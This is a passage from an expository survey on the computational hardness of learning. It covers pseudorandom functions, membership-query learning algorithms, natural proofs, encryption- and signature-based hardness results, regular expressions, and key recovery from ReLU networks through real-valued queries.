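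Letting the learner choose its own challenge does not help either. In the test that Goldreich and colleagues describe, the learner picks any input it has not yet queried and receives the function's true value there and a random string, in random order. If the function family is pseudorandom, no efficient learner can identify the true value noticeably better than chance.

### Shallow circuits that nobody can learn

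These circuits can be very deep, since the tree applies $G$ in sequence $n$ times. Neural networks usually have a modest number of layers, so it matters whether shallow circuits can also be unlearnable.

Naor and Reingold, in *Number Theoretic Constructions of Efficient Pseudo Random Functions*, gave a version of the tree that collapses to a few layers. They work in a group of prime order $q$ with a generator $g$, so that every element of the group is a power of $g$. The key consists of $n+1$ random exponents $a_0,\dots,a_n$. The root of the tree holds $g^{a_0}$. At level $i$, going left leaves the element unchanged and going right raises it to the power $a_i$. These steps combine into one formula:

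$$F(x)=g^{\,a_0\prod_{i:\,x_i=1}a_i}.$$

A toy example uses the powers of 2 modulo 23, which form a group of order 11, and the key $(3,2,5,7)$. On input 101 the exponent is $3\cdot2\cdot7=42$, or 9 modulo 11, so the output is $2^9=512$, or 6 modulo 23. The values along the path down the tree are 8, 18, 18 and 6.

The construction relies on the decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH) assumption that no efficient algorithm given $g^a$ and $g^b$ can tell $g^{ab}$ from a random element of the group. Threshold circuits can compute the function with polynomial size and constant depth, meaning that the number of layers does not grow with $n$. These circuits are made of threshold units, so they are shallow neural networks on Boolean inputs.

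An efficient learner for constant-depth threshold circuits would therefore break DDH. More precisely, Bogdanov and Rosen state that if breaking DDH takes a circuit of size $t$, breaking the function takes one of size roughly $t^{1/3}$, up to factors that depend on $n$ and on the advantage. They consider it reasonable to assume that $t$ is at least $2^{\lambda^\alpha}$ for some constant $\alpha>0$, where $\lambda$ is now the bit length of the group's order. Under this assumption, learning also takes time exponential in some power of $\lambda$. The exponent $\alpha$ cannot be much more than 1/3, because the best classical algorithms for discrete logarithms break DDH in time about $2^{\lambda^{1/3}}$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

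Banerjee, Peikert and Rosen based another shallow function on the problem of learning with errors (LWE). In this problem there is a secret vector $s$ of $d$ numbers modulo $q$, and the observer receives many random vectors $a$, each with the value of

$$\langle a,s\rangle+e \pmod q,$$

where $e$ is a small random error. Without the errors, linear algebra would recover $s$ from about $d$ such equations. With them, nobody knows an efficient way even to tell the values from random numbers.

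A function must always give the same output for the same input, so it cannot add fresh random error. Banerjee and colleagues round the output instead, which also hides the low-order digits. Their key is a vector $a$ and $n$ matrices $S_1,\dots,S_n$ with small entries. The function multiplies $a$ by the matrices $S_i$ for which $x_i=1$ and rounds each coordinate to one of $p$ values, with $p$ much smaller than $q$. Constant-depth threshold circuits can compute this function too, and an efficient learner for it would solve LWE. No known quantum algorithm has a substantial advantage on LWE, whereas a large quantum computer could break DDH.

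However, the proof requires a modulus $q$ larger than about $(dB)^{n+1}$, where $B$ bounds the size of the matrix entries and errors. A practical version called SPRING uses $d=n=128$ and $q=257$, and runs about four times slower than the standard cipher AES-128 in software. For those values of $d$ and $n$, the proof would need a modulus more than 900 bits long, so it doesn't apply to SPRING, and the evidence for SPRING's security is the lack of known attacks.

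Miles and Viola designed other candidate pseudorandom functions, modelled on practical ciphers. If their security conjectures are right, shallow threshold circuits of size $n^{1+\epsilon}$, only slightly more than linear, are hard to learn for any constant $\epsilon>0$.

Kharitonov (1993), in *Cryptographic hardness of distribution-specific learning*, studied weaker circuits, which have constant depth and only AND, OR and NOT gates. He assumed that factoring Blum integers is exponentially hard, meaning that it takes time $2^{m^\alpha}$ for $m$-bit numbers and some constant $\alpha>0$. A Blum integer is the product of two distinct primes that both leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Under this assumption, learning these circuits requires quasi-polynomial time, even if the learner can make membership queries and needs to do well only on uniformly random inputs.

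Quasi-polynomial time means $2^{(\log n)^c}$ for some constant $c>1$. This grows faster than any polynomial but much slower than $2^n$. With 1,024 input bits and $c=2$, it is $2^{100}$.

The bound is this size because AND/OR circuits cannot compute a strong pseudorandom function of all $n$ input bits, but they can compute one on a block of $m=(\log n)^c$ bits. Breaking this function takes time $2^{m^\alpha}=2^{(\log n)^{c\alpha}}$, which is more than any polynomial in $n$ once $c\alpha>1$. A larger $c$ requires more layers, but the number of layers does not depend on $n$.

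Kharitonov's bound cannot be improved much, because Linial, Mansour and Nisan had already found an algorithm that learns these circuits in quasi-polynomial time from uniformly random examples alone. So if the factoring assumption is true, membership queries can speed up learning AND/OR circuits somewhat, but not to polynomial time.

### Classes that queries make learnable

Membership queries make some simpler functions much easier to learn. Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton proposed a function with two secret sets of $\log_2 n$ input positions. It outputs the exclusive-or of the majority vote of the bits in one set and the parity (odd or even) of the bits in the other. They conjectured that no efficient algorithm can predict it from random examples, and the best known methods take time $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$. But a learner with membership queries can find the relevant bits by the same halving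 method that the bank used on its loan applications, and then query every setting of those bits. For $n=1{,}024$, there are at most 20 relevant bits, so they have at most $2^{20}$ settings, or about a million.

Kushilevitz and Mansour showed how to learn decision trees under the uniform distribution. Write the function's output as $+1$ for yes and $-1$ for no. For each set $A$ of input positions, let $\chi_A(x)$ be $+1$ if $x$ has an even number of 1s in $A$, and $-1$ otherwise. Every function is a weighted sum of these parities:

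$$f(x)=\sum_A \hat f(A)\,\chi_A(x),\qquad \hat f(A)=\mathbb{E}_x[f(x)\chi_A(x)].$$

The squares of the weights add up to 1. A learner can easily estimate any single weight from random examples, but there are $2^n$ of them, so it needs some way to find the large ones.

A decision tree with few leaves has few large weights. For a path that tests $\ell$ bits, the function that is 1 on inputs that follow the path and 0 elsewhere is a product of $\ell$ factors of the form $(1\pm(-1)^{x_i})/2$. Multiplying them out gives $2^\ell$ parities with weights $\pm2^{-\ell}$, whose absolute values add up to 1. A tree with $s$ leaves combines $s$ such paths, so the sum of all $|\hat f(A)|$ is at most $s$. If the learner ignores every weight smaller than $\theta=\varepsilon/s$ in absolute value, the squares of the ignored weights add up to at most $\theta s=\varepsilon$. The sign of the remaining sum then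 disagrees with the tree on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.

To find the large weights, the learner repeatedly splits the sets $A$ into groups, first by whether they contain position 1, then by whether they contain position 2, and so on. After $j$ splits, each group consists of the sets that have the same members $\alpha$ among the first $j$ positions. The sum of the squared weights in the group is

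$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y',z}\left[f(yz)\,f(y'z)\,\chi_\alpha(y)\,\chi_\alpha(y')\right],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are random strings of $j$ bits and $z$ is a random string of $n-j$ bits. To estimate this, the learner needs pairs of inputs that end in the same $z$. It can easily make such queries, whereas random examples would almost never include such a pair when $z$ is long. The learner drops any group whose total is below $\theta^2$, and since all the squares add up to 1, at most $1/\theta^2$ groups can survive each round. For a tree with 20 leaves and an allowed error of 5%, that is at most 160,000 groups, even if there are 1,000 input bits and hence $2^{1000}$ sets.

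Jackson extended this approach to formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which are an OR of terms, each an AND of conditions. A DNF formula can have many small weights that matter together, so finding the large ones is not always enough. But under any distribution $D$, a formula with $s$ terms has a correlation of at least $1/(2s+1)$ with some parity or its negation. To see this, let $p$ be the probability under $D$ that the formula is true.

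- If $p\ge s/(2s+1)$, some term is true with probability at least $p/s\ge1/(2s+1)$. The formula is true whenever the term is, so its correlation with the term, written as 0 or 1, equals that probability. The term is a sum of parities with absolute weights adding up to 1, just like a path in a decision tree, so at least one of those parities must have a correlation this large.
- If $p$ is smaller, always guessing "no" gives a correlation of $1-2p>1/(2s+1)$, and a constant guess corresponds to the parity of the empty set.

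Jackson's algorithm finds such a parity with a version of the Kushilevitz–Mansour search. It then gives more weight to the inputs on which its current guess is wrong, finds another parity, and combines the results after many rounds. This learns DNF formulas in polynomial time under the uniform distribution. (It does not settle whether they are learnable under every distribution, a question that digital signatures help to answer.)

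Even where these algorithms apply, their accuracy guarantee covers only uniformly random bit strings, and real loan applications are not distributed that way. A bank could recover a decision tree to within 5% error under the uniform distribution and still have a copy that is wrong about most of its customers.

### Circuit lower bounds and learning algorithms

Most circuit classes that researchers know how to learn are ones whose limitations they can prove. For instance, constant-depth AND/OR circuits need exponential size to compute the parity of their inputs. Boppana found a simple test that reflects this limitation by flipping one random bit of a random input and checking whether the output changes. The output of a small constant-depth circuit usually stays the same, whereas a random function's output changes half the time and parity always changes. The test therefore shows that such circuits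 cannot be pseudorandom functions.

Razborov and Rudich found that many proofs of circuit lower bounds contain a test of this kind. They called a property of functions natural for a class of circuits if every function in the class has it, at least half of all functions lack it, and an algorithm can check it from a function's truth table in time polynomial in the size of the table. Such an algorithm is a distinguisher with advantage at least 1/2.

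Pseudorandom functions can also block natural proofs, a common way of proving circuit lower bounds. A natural proof's test may take time $2^{O(n)}$, because a truth table has $2^n$ entries, but a pseudorandom function with a long enough key can still pass it. If DDH or LWE takes time $2^{\lambda^\alpha}$ to break, a key of length polynomial in $n$ is enough. Constant-depth threshold circuits could then compute functions that pass every such test, so no natural proof could prove lower bounds against these circuits. The same assumption also rules out efficient learners for shallow threshold networks.

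In 2016, Carmosino and colleagues showed how to turn a natural property into a learner. Let $f$ be the unknown function. Their method uses a long random string $z$ and, for each short string $y$ of $\ell$ bits, a set $S_y$ of $n$ positions in $z$, such that any two of these sets overlap only slightly. Define a new function $g_z$ whose value at $y$ is $f$ applied to the bits of $z$ in $S_y$. The learner then proceeds in roughly three steps:

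1. If $f$ has a small circuit in the class, so does $g_z$. The natural property therefore holds for every $g_z$ but fails for at least half of all functions on $\ell$ bits, so it distinguishes the truth table of $g_z$ from a random table.
2. Replace the entries of the table by random bits one at a time. At some entry $y$, the property's probability of holding must change noticeably. If the learner puts an input $x$ into the positions $S_y$, the correct value of that entry is $f(x)$, and the test gives a guess about it that is slightly better than chance.
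3. To run the test, the learner also needs other entries of the table. Each of them depends on only a few bits of $x$, because the sets hardly overlap, so the learner can fix the rest of $z$ and obtain all possible values in advance with membership queries.

Carmosino and colleagues get from a slight advantage to high accuracy by applying the method to a harder function that combines many copies of $f$. Predicting the harder function even slightly better than chance is enough to approximate $f$ well.

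The running time depends mainly on $2^\ell$, the size of the table. Since $g_z$ has a circuit of size polynomial in $n$, $\ell$ must be large enough for the lower bound to rule out circuits of that size. Razborov and Smolensky had proved exponential lower bounds for constant-depth circuits with AND, OR and parity gates. For these circuits, $\ell$ can be as small as a power of $\log n$, so the learner runs in quasi-polynomial time. The method of Linial, Mansour and Nisan does not cover this class, because it uses only parities of a few input bits, and a single parity gate can depend on every input bit.

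Learning algorithms can also produce lower bounds. Suppose a deterministic algorithm learns every function in some class from membership queries. We run it and answer 0 to every query until it outputs a hypothesis $h$. Let $g$ be the function that is 0 at every queried input and $1-h(x)$ at every other input $x$. If $g$ were in the class, the learner would have received these same answers from $g$ and should have output a good approximation to it, but $h$ disagrees with $g$ at every input the learner did not query. So $g$ is outside the class. If the learner is fast, $g$ is also easy to compute, by running the learner, checking whether it queried $x$, and evaluating $h(x)$ if it did not.

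An efficient deterministic learner for all circuits of size $n^2$ would therefore produce a function that is computable in polynomial time but has no circuit of size $n^2$. Complexity theorists have tried for decades to prove that such functions exist. Anyone who finds a fast learner for a rich class of circuits would also solve a hard problem in complexity theory, which may partly explain why such learners are scarce.

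The survey *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) extends these connections to randomized and quantum learners. It also relates learning to problems such as deciding whether a given truth table has a small circuit. In some settings, an efficient algorithm for such a problem exists exactly when an efficient learner does. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, however, efficient learners still cannot learn polynomial-size circuits in general.

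It is less clear whether the converse holds, that is, whether hardness of learning implies secure cryptography. Learning is hard in the usual sense if every efficient algorithm fails on some circuit, which may differ between algorithms. Cryptography needs a single way of generating random functions that defeats every efficient algorithm. Goldberg and colleagues explain that hardness of learning may therefore yield only weaker objects, such as one-way functions that depend on an additional public string. Each attacker fails for infinitely many such strings, but there may be no single string that works against all attackers. As far as anyone has proved, polynomial-size circuits could be hard to learn in the worst case even if one-way functions do not exist.

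## Formulas and automata built from encryption and signature schemes

Public-key encryption is another source of functions that are hard to learn, and some of them have very simple programs. Alice publishes one key that anyone can use to encrypt messages to her, and keeps secret a second key that decrypts them. Kearns and Valiant treat Eve, an eavesdropper, as a learner. Eve can encrypt as many messages of her own as she likes, and each ciphertext paired with its message is a random example of Alice's decryption function. If Eve could learn the function from these examples, she could read Alice's messages. The function has a short program, because Alice's own computer runs it, so only the amount of computation needed to find that program protects Alice.

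### Learning from examples as code-breaking

In the RSA system, Alice chooses two large primes $p$ and $q$ and publishes their product $N$ and an exponent $e$. The ciphertext of a message $x$ is $x^e$ modulo $N$. Because she knows the primes, Alice can compute a secret exponent $d$ with

$$(x^e)^d=x \pmod N.$$

Nobody knows an efficient way to find $x$ from $x^e \bmod N$, $N$ and $e$. Alexi and colleagues proved that guessing whether $x$ is odd or even with a success rate noticeably above one half is just as hard. The function to learn can therefore take a ciphertext and return only the last bit of the message.

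Raising a ciphertext $r$ to the power $d$ normally takes a long chain of multiplications. To shorten it, Kearns and Valiant add the numbers $r, r^2, r^4, r^8,\dots$ modulo $N$ to the input. Eve can compute these herself by repeated squaring, so they don't help her. But someone who knows $d$ only has to multiply some of these numbers together.

For example, take $N=55$ and $e=3$, for which $d=27$. The message 7 encrypts to $7^3=343$, which is 13 modulo 55. The list begins 13, 4, 16, 36, 31, which are the powers of 13 with exponents 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Since $27=1+2+8+16$, the decryption program computes $13\cdot4\cdot36\cdot31$ and gets 7 modulo 55. The message is odd, so the function returns 1. The only secret is which numbers on the list to multiply. With 1,024-bit primes, the whole input is about 4.2 million bits long and the secret is a number of at most 2,048 bits.

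A circuit with depth logarithmic in the input length can do this multiplication. Any such circuit can be rewritten as a polynomial-size Boolean formula, which is a circuit that cannot reuse intermediate results because each gate feeds only one other gate. An efficient learner for polynomial-size formulas would therefore break RSA, even if it beat random guessing by only $1/p(n)$ for some polynomial $p$.

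Kearns and Valiant prove the same result from two other assumptions. One is that factoring Blum integers is hard. The other is that it is hard to recognise quadratic residues, which are the numbers that are squares modulo $N$. Here Eve can make positive examples by squaring random numbers, but she cannot tell whether a given number is a negative example. She gets around this by trial and error:

1. She draws a random number $u$ that passes an easy test, which all squares and an equal number of non-squares pass.
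2. She trains the learner with random squares $y^2$ as positive examples and numbers of the form $uy^2$ as negative ones. If $u$ is a non-square, all the labels are correct.
3. She checks the program that the learner returns. It should accept noticeably more than half of a fresh batch of squares, but only about half of all numbers that pass the test. If it fails, she picks another $u$.

Any one of the three assumptions also makes constant-depth threshold circuits hard to learn from random examples. The same is true of DFAs, even ones that accept only strings of a single length, because Pitt and Warmuth showed that a learner for such automata could also learn formulas.

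The result for threshold circuits also applies to training neural networks. Suppose a small threshold network of a certain constant depth fits a set of labelled examples. Kearns and Valiant prove that finding a network that fits them is intractable under the same assumptions, even if its size may be the smallest network's size raised to any fixed power, times $|S|^\beta$ for some $\beta<1$, where $|S|$ is the number of bits in the data. This is because a network that fits the data and is much shorter than the data will usually predict new examples well, so anyone who could find one could also learn the class.

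### Encryption that survives decryption requests

A learner with membership queries can have ciphertexts of its choice decrypted, which an eavesdropper cannot. With queries, L* can learn DFAs efficiently. Kearns and Valiant's hardness result also covers read-once formulas, in which each variable appears only once, but Angluin, Hellerstein and Karpinski found an algorithm that learns them efficiently with queries.

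Many encryption systems also fail against an attacker who can request decryptions. Rabin's system encrypts a message by squaring it modulo $N$, and breaking it is as hard as factoring $N$. Suppose $N=77$ and a service decrypts by returning a square root of any number Eve submits. Eve picks 10, squares it to get 100, or 23 modulo 77, and asks for a square root of 23. The four square roots are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the service returns 45, Eve computes the greatest common divisor of $45-10=35$ and 77, which is 7. This gives her the factors of $N$, so she can decrypt every message. The attack works half the time for a random starting number.

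Angluin and Kharitonov therefore needed an encryption system that resists a chosen-ciphertext attack. In this attack, the attacker knows the public key and can have any strings decrypted. The attacker then receives an encryption of a random bit $b$ and must guess $b$ without requesting more decryptions. The system is secure if no efficient attacker guesses correctly with probability more than $1/2+1/p(n)$, for any polynomial $p$ and all sufficiently large key sizes $n$.

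This is almost exactly the prediction game for a learner with membership queries. Take as the unknown function the one that returns 1 on strings that decrypt to 1, and suppose that an efficient learner can predict it with error at most 1/4. Eve can run the learner as follows:

1. When the learner makes a membership query, Eve requests the decryption of that string and passes on the answer.
2. When the learner asks for a random example, she tosses a coin to choose a bit, encrypts it with the public key, and hands over the ciphertext with the bit as its label.
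3. When the learner asks for its challenge input, she requests her own challenge and passes it on. She then gives the learner's prediction as her guess.

The learner receives the same information as in the prediction game when the inputs are encryptions of random bits. It must therefore be right with probability at least 3/4, and so is Eve. So if the system is secure, no class that contains its decryption functions at polynomial size is efficiently predictable, even with membership queries.

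Naor and Yung built the first public-key system with this kind of security, assuming that quadratic residues are hard to recognise. It encrypts each bit under two separate keys and attaches a proof that the two ciphertexts contain the same bit. Later versions need only one of Kearns and Valiant's three assumptions. Boolean formulas and constant-depth threshold circuits can decrypt in these systems, again with the help of extra numbers in the input. If any of the three assumptions is true, Angluin and Kharitonov conclude that no efficient algorithm can predict the following classes with queries:

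- Boolean formulas, including those in which each variable appears at most three times.
- Threshold circuits of some sufficiently large constant depth.
- Unions and intersections of several DFAs, which accept a string if at least one of the automata accepts it or if all of them do.
- Two-way DFAs, which can move back and forth over the input.
- Nondeterministic finite automata (NFAs), which may have several possible transitions for the same symbol and accept if any sequence of choices leads to an accepting state.
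- Context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures such as balanced brackets.

They also use a stronger kind of encryption, by Dolev, Dwork and Naor, to show that these classes remain unpredictable even if the learner can keep making queries after seeing the challenge, as long as it does not query the challenge itself.

### Carrying hardness from one class to another

The encryption proof gives the result for formulas directly, and reductions extend it to most of the other classes on the list. A reduction from a class $C$ to a class $C'$ turns any learner for $C'$ into a learner for $C$, so if $C$ is hard to predict, $C'$ is too. For learners that use only random examples, Pitt and Warmuth had defined such reductions with two translations. One turns each function $c$ in $C$ into a function $g(c)$ in $C'$ that is at most polynomially larger. The other turns each input $x$ into $f(x)$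 such that $g(c)$ accepts $f(x)$ exactly when $c$ accepts $x$.

With membership queries, the learner for $C'$ may also query malformed strings, which are not the translation of any $x$. Angluin and Kharitonov therefore add a third translation, $h$, for queries. If the learner queries $f(x)$, then $h$ returns $x$, and the simulation queries $x$ instead. For a malformed string, $h$ returns a fixed answer that must be correct whatever the unknown function $c$ is, so the functions in $C'$ must be able to reject all malformed strings or accept all of them.

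Their worked example reduces general formulas to formulas that use each variable at most three times. Take the formula

$$(\neg x_1\vee x_3\vee x_4)\wedge(x_1\vee x_2\vee\neg x_3).$$

It has four variables and six places where a variable appears. The input translation replaces each bit by six copies of itself, so that 1101 becomes 111111 111111 000000 111111. The 24 new variables come in four groups of six, one group for each old variable. Each appearance of an old variable now gets its own copy from the right group:

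$$(\neg x_1\vee x_{13}\vee x_{19})\wedge(x_2\vee x_7\vee\neg x_{14}).$$

Each new variable appears at most once in this formula. To reject malformed inputs, the reduction adds a ring of implications for each group. For the first group, it is

$$(x_1\to x_2)\wedge(x_2\to x_3)\wedge(x_3\to x_4)\wedge(x_4\to x_5)\wedge(x_5\to x_6)\wedge(x_6\to x_1).$$

If any variable in the group is 1, the others must be 1 too, so the ring is satisfied only when all six are equal. The ring uses each variable twice, which brings the total to three uses per variable. If the learner queries 111111 000000 111111 000000, the simulation queries 1010. If the learner changes the fifth bit to 0, the first six bits are no longer equal, so the simulation answers "no" without querying anything.

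The same construction shows that combining easy functions can produce a hard one. The first, third and fifth implications in each ring use every variable once, and so do the second, fourth and sixth. The final formula is therefore an AND of three read-once formulas. An efficient learner with queries can learn a single read-once formula but, under the cryptographic assumptions, not an AND of three. Angluin and Kharitonov left open the case of two. Either answer implies that some class is predictable with queries although ANDs of two of its members are not.

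Malformed inputs are also the reason that queries make single DFAs learnable but not intersections of DFAs. Pitt and Warmuth's reduction to DFAs starts from programs that use a logarithmic amount of memory. Such a program may read the bits of its input $w$ many times and in any order, but a DFA reads its input once, from left to right. The reduction therefore repeats $w$ many times in a row, and the automaton uses each new copy to read the next bit the program requires.

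Suppose $w$ has 40 bits. A single DFA that accepts only strings made of identical copies of $w$ must be in a different state for each possible $w$ after reading the first copy, so it needs at least $2^{40}$ states, or about 1.1 trillion. An intersection of much smaller automata can accept the same strings. For each of the 40 positions, one automaton checks that the bit in that position is the same in every copy. It tracks only its place in the current copy and one stored bit, which takes at most 121 states. One more automaton checks the total length. A union of automata can instead accept every malformed string, because only one automaton has to find a mismatch. An NFA can do the same by guessing which position to check.

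L* can learn the DFAs that Pitt and Warmuth's reduction produces if it can make queries, so queries on malformed strings, whose copies of the input disagree, must reveal a good deal about those DFAs. Angluin and Kharitonov note that, under the same assumptions, DFAs become unlearnable again if the learner may query only well-formed strings. A loan service that returned an error message for every malformed application could have this effect. Its automaton would be no more complicated than before, but the bank would lose the queries that made it learnable.

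### Inputs that count only if someone has signed them

The encryption theorem does not cover DNF formulas or formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF). A CNF formula is an AND of clauses, each an OR of conditions. For both kinds of formula, Angluin and Kharitonov use digital signatures to make membership queries useless.

Suppose a loan classifier rejects every application that lacks an income certificate with the tax office's valid digital signature. A bank that wants to know how the decision depends on income cannot find out by changing the income on an application and querying the classifier, because the old signature doesn't match the new figure and the classifier rejects the altered application. The bank can use only the certificates that its customers bring in, and it would have seen the decisions on those without making any queries.

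To build this into a CNF formula $\phi$, Angluin and Kharitonov define a larger formula $\phi'$ with inputs $x$, $y$ and $z$. It is true if $\phi(x)$ is true, $y$ is a valid signature for $x$ under a fixed public key, and $z$ is a complete record of the signature-checking program accepting $x$ and $y$. A CNF formula can check this record because each step depends on only a few bits of the previous step, and a few short clauses can test whether it is correct.

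Suppose an efficient learner can predict all CNF formulas with membership queries. Then a new learner can use it to predict $\phi$ from random examples alone. The new learner generates a pair of keys and runs the old one on $\phi'$. Whenever the old learner requests a random example, the new one draws a labelled example of $\phi$, signs it, adds the record, and passes it on with the same label. It signs the challenge input in the same way. When the old learner makes a membership query, the new one checks whether the query contains a valid signature on an $x$ that it has already drawn. If so, it returns the stored label; otherwise, it returns 0.

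This answer can be wrong only if the query contains a valid signature on an $x$ that the new learner has not signed, which would mean the old learner had forged a signature. If forgery is infeasible, all the answers are correct in almost every run, and the old learner's queries do not help it.

Angluin and Kharitonov run the old learner with an allowed error of 1/8. If the new learner is wrong more than a quarter of the time, then at least one run in eight must contain a forgery. They use this to build a forger that has only the public key and access to a signing service. The forger must generate its own random examples of $\phi$, so it needs a description of $\phi$ and of the input distribution. There may be no efficient way to find a formula and distribution on which the new learner fails, so the proof gives the forger this description as built-in advice, with different advice for each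 input length.

The proof therefore needs signatures that are secure against forgers with such advice. They exist if there is a one-way function that no family of polynomial-size circuits can invert. This nonuniform assumption is stronger than the usual one, which rules out only inversion by a single efficient algorithm for all input lengths. The advice must also be of polynomial size, so the theorem covers only polynomial-size formulas and distributions that a polynomial-size circuit can generate. Angluin and Kharitonov call a class "bounded" predictable if an efficient algorithm can predict it from random examples under these limits.

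Under the nonuniform assumption, CNF formulas are either bounded predictable from random examples alone or not efficiently predictable even with membership queries. The same holds for DNF formulas, because the negation of a CNF formula is a DNF formula. In the negated construction, every unsigned input returns 1 instead of 0. This is consistent with Jackson's algorithm, which learns DNF formulas with queries under the uniform distribution. A uniformly random string almost never contains a valid signature, so a learner that always gives the same answer on these formulas is almost always right.

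The hard distributions in the encryption and signature proofs differ in whether the learner can generate typical inputs itself, which matters to an auditor. In the encryption proof it can, because anyone can encrypt a random bit with the public key. In the signature proof, typical inputs contain valid signatures, which only the holder of the secret key can produce. Angluin and Kharitonov therefore left open whether queries might help with CNF formulas, DNF formulas or threshold circuits of small constant depth when the learner can itself generate inputs from the distribution. A bank that can make realistic applications without anyone else's signature is in this more favourable position.

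### Regular expressions

Angluin and Kharitonov's theorem left open whether DNF formulas are learnable without queries, and later work gave evidence that they are not. *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (Attias, Reyzin and colleagues, 2025) combines this evidence with the signature theorem to prove hardness for regular expressions. Tools such as grep, Perl, Python and Excel use regular expressions to find patterns in text, such as the house number in an address. A plain regular expression combines symbols using concatenation, union (written $\vee$) and the star, which allows any number of repetitions. For example, $(0\vee1)^*1$ describes all strings of 0s and 1s that end in 1.

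Regular expressions, DFAs and NFAs all describe the same languages, but a short description in one notation can be extremely long in another. Consider the strings whose fortieth symbol from the end is a 1. The expression

$$(0\vee1)^*\,1\,(0\vee1)^{39}$$

describes them with 122 symbols and operators, if we write out all 39 repetitions. A DFA for this language has to keep track of the last 40 symbols, so it needs $2^{40}$ states. L* runs in time polynomial in the number of states, which here is exponential in the length of the expression. An efficient learner for regular expressions would have to run in time polynomial in that length.

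Attias and colleagues compile what is known about each notation. In the table, "hard" means that no efficient learner exists if certain cryptographic or average-case assumptions are true.

| Notation | Random examples, any distribution | With queries, any distribution | With queries, uniform distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFA | Hard | Efficient | Efficient |
| NFA | Hard | Hard | Open |
| Plain regular expression | Hard | Hard | Open |
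| Regular expression with intersection or complement | Hard | Hard | Hard |

For arbitrary distributions, they translate each term of a DNF formula into a string pattern. The pattern has a 1 where the term requires a 1, a 0 where it requires a 0, and $(0\vee1)$ everywhere else. On four variables, the formula $(x_1\wedge x_2\wedge\neg x_4)\vee(\neg x_1\wedge x_3)$ becomes

$$11(0\vee1)0\;\vee\;0(0\vee1)1(0\vee1).$$

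With $m$ terms and $n$ variables, the expression has length proportional to $mn$, so a learner for regular expressions could also learn DNF formulas.

Their theorem for learners with queries assumes that a nonuniform one-way function exists, which the signature argument needs. It also needs DNF formulas to be hard to learn from random examples, and any one of three further assumptions is enough for that:

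- No efficient algorithm can certify that typical random $K$-SAT formulas, which are ANDs of clauses with $K$ conditions each, have no satisfying assignment.
- It is hard to recover a hidden parity function from noisy equations that each involve only a few variables. Attias and colleagues use a variant of this assumption, known as sparse learning parity with noise.
- A simple kind of generator, called a local pseudorandom generator, is secure.

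Under these assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn regular expressions of length at most $n^\epsilon$ on $n$-bit inputs, for any constant $\epsilon>0$. The expressions can be much shorter than the strings they classify. With $\epsilon=1/2$, for example, expressions for million-bit strings have at most 1,000 symbols. The proof gets such short expressions by padding the input with extra bits that do not affect the answer.

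Proving hardness under the uniform distribution needs a different argument, because Jackson's algorithm already learns DNF formulas in that setting. Regular expressions that may also use intersection or complement can express any Boolean formula. The condition $x_i=1$ becomes the pattern $(0\vee1)^{i-1}1(0\vee1)^{n-i}$, AND becomes intersection, and OR becomes union. Complement is enough without intersection because complement and union together can express it. Kharitonov had shown that if any one of Kearns and Valiant's three assumptions holds, Boolean formulas are hard to learn under the uniform distribution, even with queries. Attias and colleagues conclude that the same is true of these extended expressions.

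For plain expressions under the uniform distribution, they prove hardness only for learners without queries, assuming that local pseudorandom generators are secure. Such a generator starts from a random seed of $n$ bits. For each output bit, it selects $k$ different seed positions at random and applies a fixed rule $P$ to the bits in those positions. The selected positions are public, and only the seed is secret. The assumption is that for every constant $s>1$, there is some constant $k$ and rule $P$ for which no efficient algorithm can distinguish $n^s$ output bits from random bits with advantage more than 1/3.

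The proof hides the seed in a regular expression. The input names $k$ positions in binary, and the expression accepts if $P$ gives 1 on the seed bits in those positions. Suppose the seed is 0110, with positions numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11. The positions that hold a 1 match $(01\vee10)$, and those that hold a 0 match $(00\vee11)$. If $k=2$ and the rule is exclusive-or, the expression is

$$\big((00\vee11)(01\vee10)\;\vee\;(01\vee10)(00\vee11)\big)(0\vee1)^*.$$

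(This rule is far too simple to be secure.) A random input nearly always specifies $k$ different positions when $n$ is large, and the full construction adds a pattern that accepts the exceptions. The generator's output bits provide uniformly random examples of the expression. If those bits were truly random, no learner could predict the labels of fresh examples much better than chance. So a learner for regular expressions that predicts labels even somewhat better than chance would break the generator.

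A learner with queries could easily recover the seed from such an expression. It can take an accepted list and a rejected list that have no positions in common, and turn the first into the second by replacing one position at a time. At some step the answer flips, and the lists before and after that step differ in only one place. The learner can then try each other position in that place and use the answers to find the seed bits. This leaves two possibilities for the whole seed, and further queries can decide between them. A proof of hardness for learners with queries would therefore need a different construction. Attias and colleagues list as an open question whether any efficient algorithm can learn plain regular expressions or NFAs with membership queries under the uniform distribution.

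## Neural networks with real-valued inputs

In every hardness proof so far, the unknown program reads a string of symbols, and the learner can query only such strings. A neural network usually accepts any real number in each input field. If a field is meant to hold 1 for customers who own their home and 0 for everyone else, the bank can enter 0.5 or −7, and the loan classifier will still return a number. The answers to such queries can reveal secrets that the answers to bit-string queries do not.

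### Queries between the bits

A single ReLU unit can check a password. For the password 101, the unit

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2+x_3-1)$$

outputs 1 at 101 and 0 at the other seven bit strings. For a longer password, the unit gives weight $+1$ to each input where the password has a 1 and $-1$ to each of the others, with a constant chosen so that only the password itself produces a 1.

A learner that queries only bit strings may need almost $2^n$ queries to find an $n$-bit password. *Deep Neural Cryptography* shows how to find it with $n$ real-valued queries. The learner sets every input to 0.5, then adds $n$ to one input at a time. The sum inside the ReLU becomes $1+n/2$ if the password bit in that position is 1 and $1-3n/2$ if it is 0, so the output is positive exactly when the bit is 1. For a 40-bit password, each output is either 21 or 0. At 1,000 queries a second, this search takes 0.04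 seconds, while trying every bit string takes 35 years.

*Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Shamir's talk, shows that ciphers leak in a similar way. It builds the cipher AES-128 out of ReLU units in the most natural way and recovers the key in every trial. AES first takes the exclusive-or of each message byte with a key byte, then looks up the result in a fixed table, the S-box. For bits $x$ and $k$, the exclusive-or is $|x-k|$, which two ReLU units can compute. Each output bit of the S-box is 1 for 128 of the 256 possible input bytes, so the network computes it as a sum of 128 units like the password unit, one for each of those bytes.

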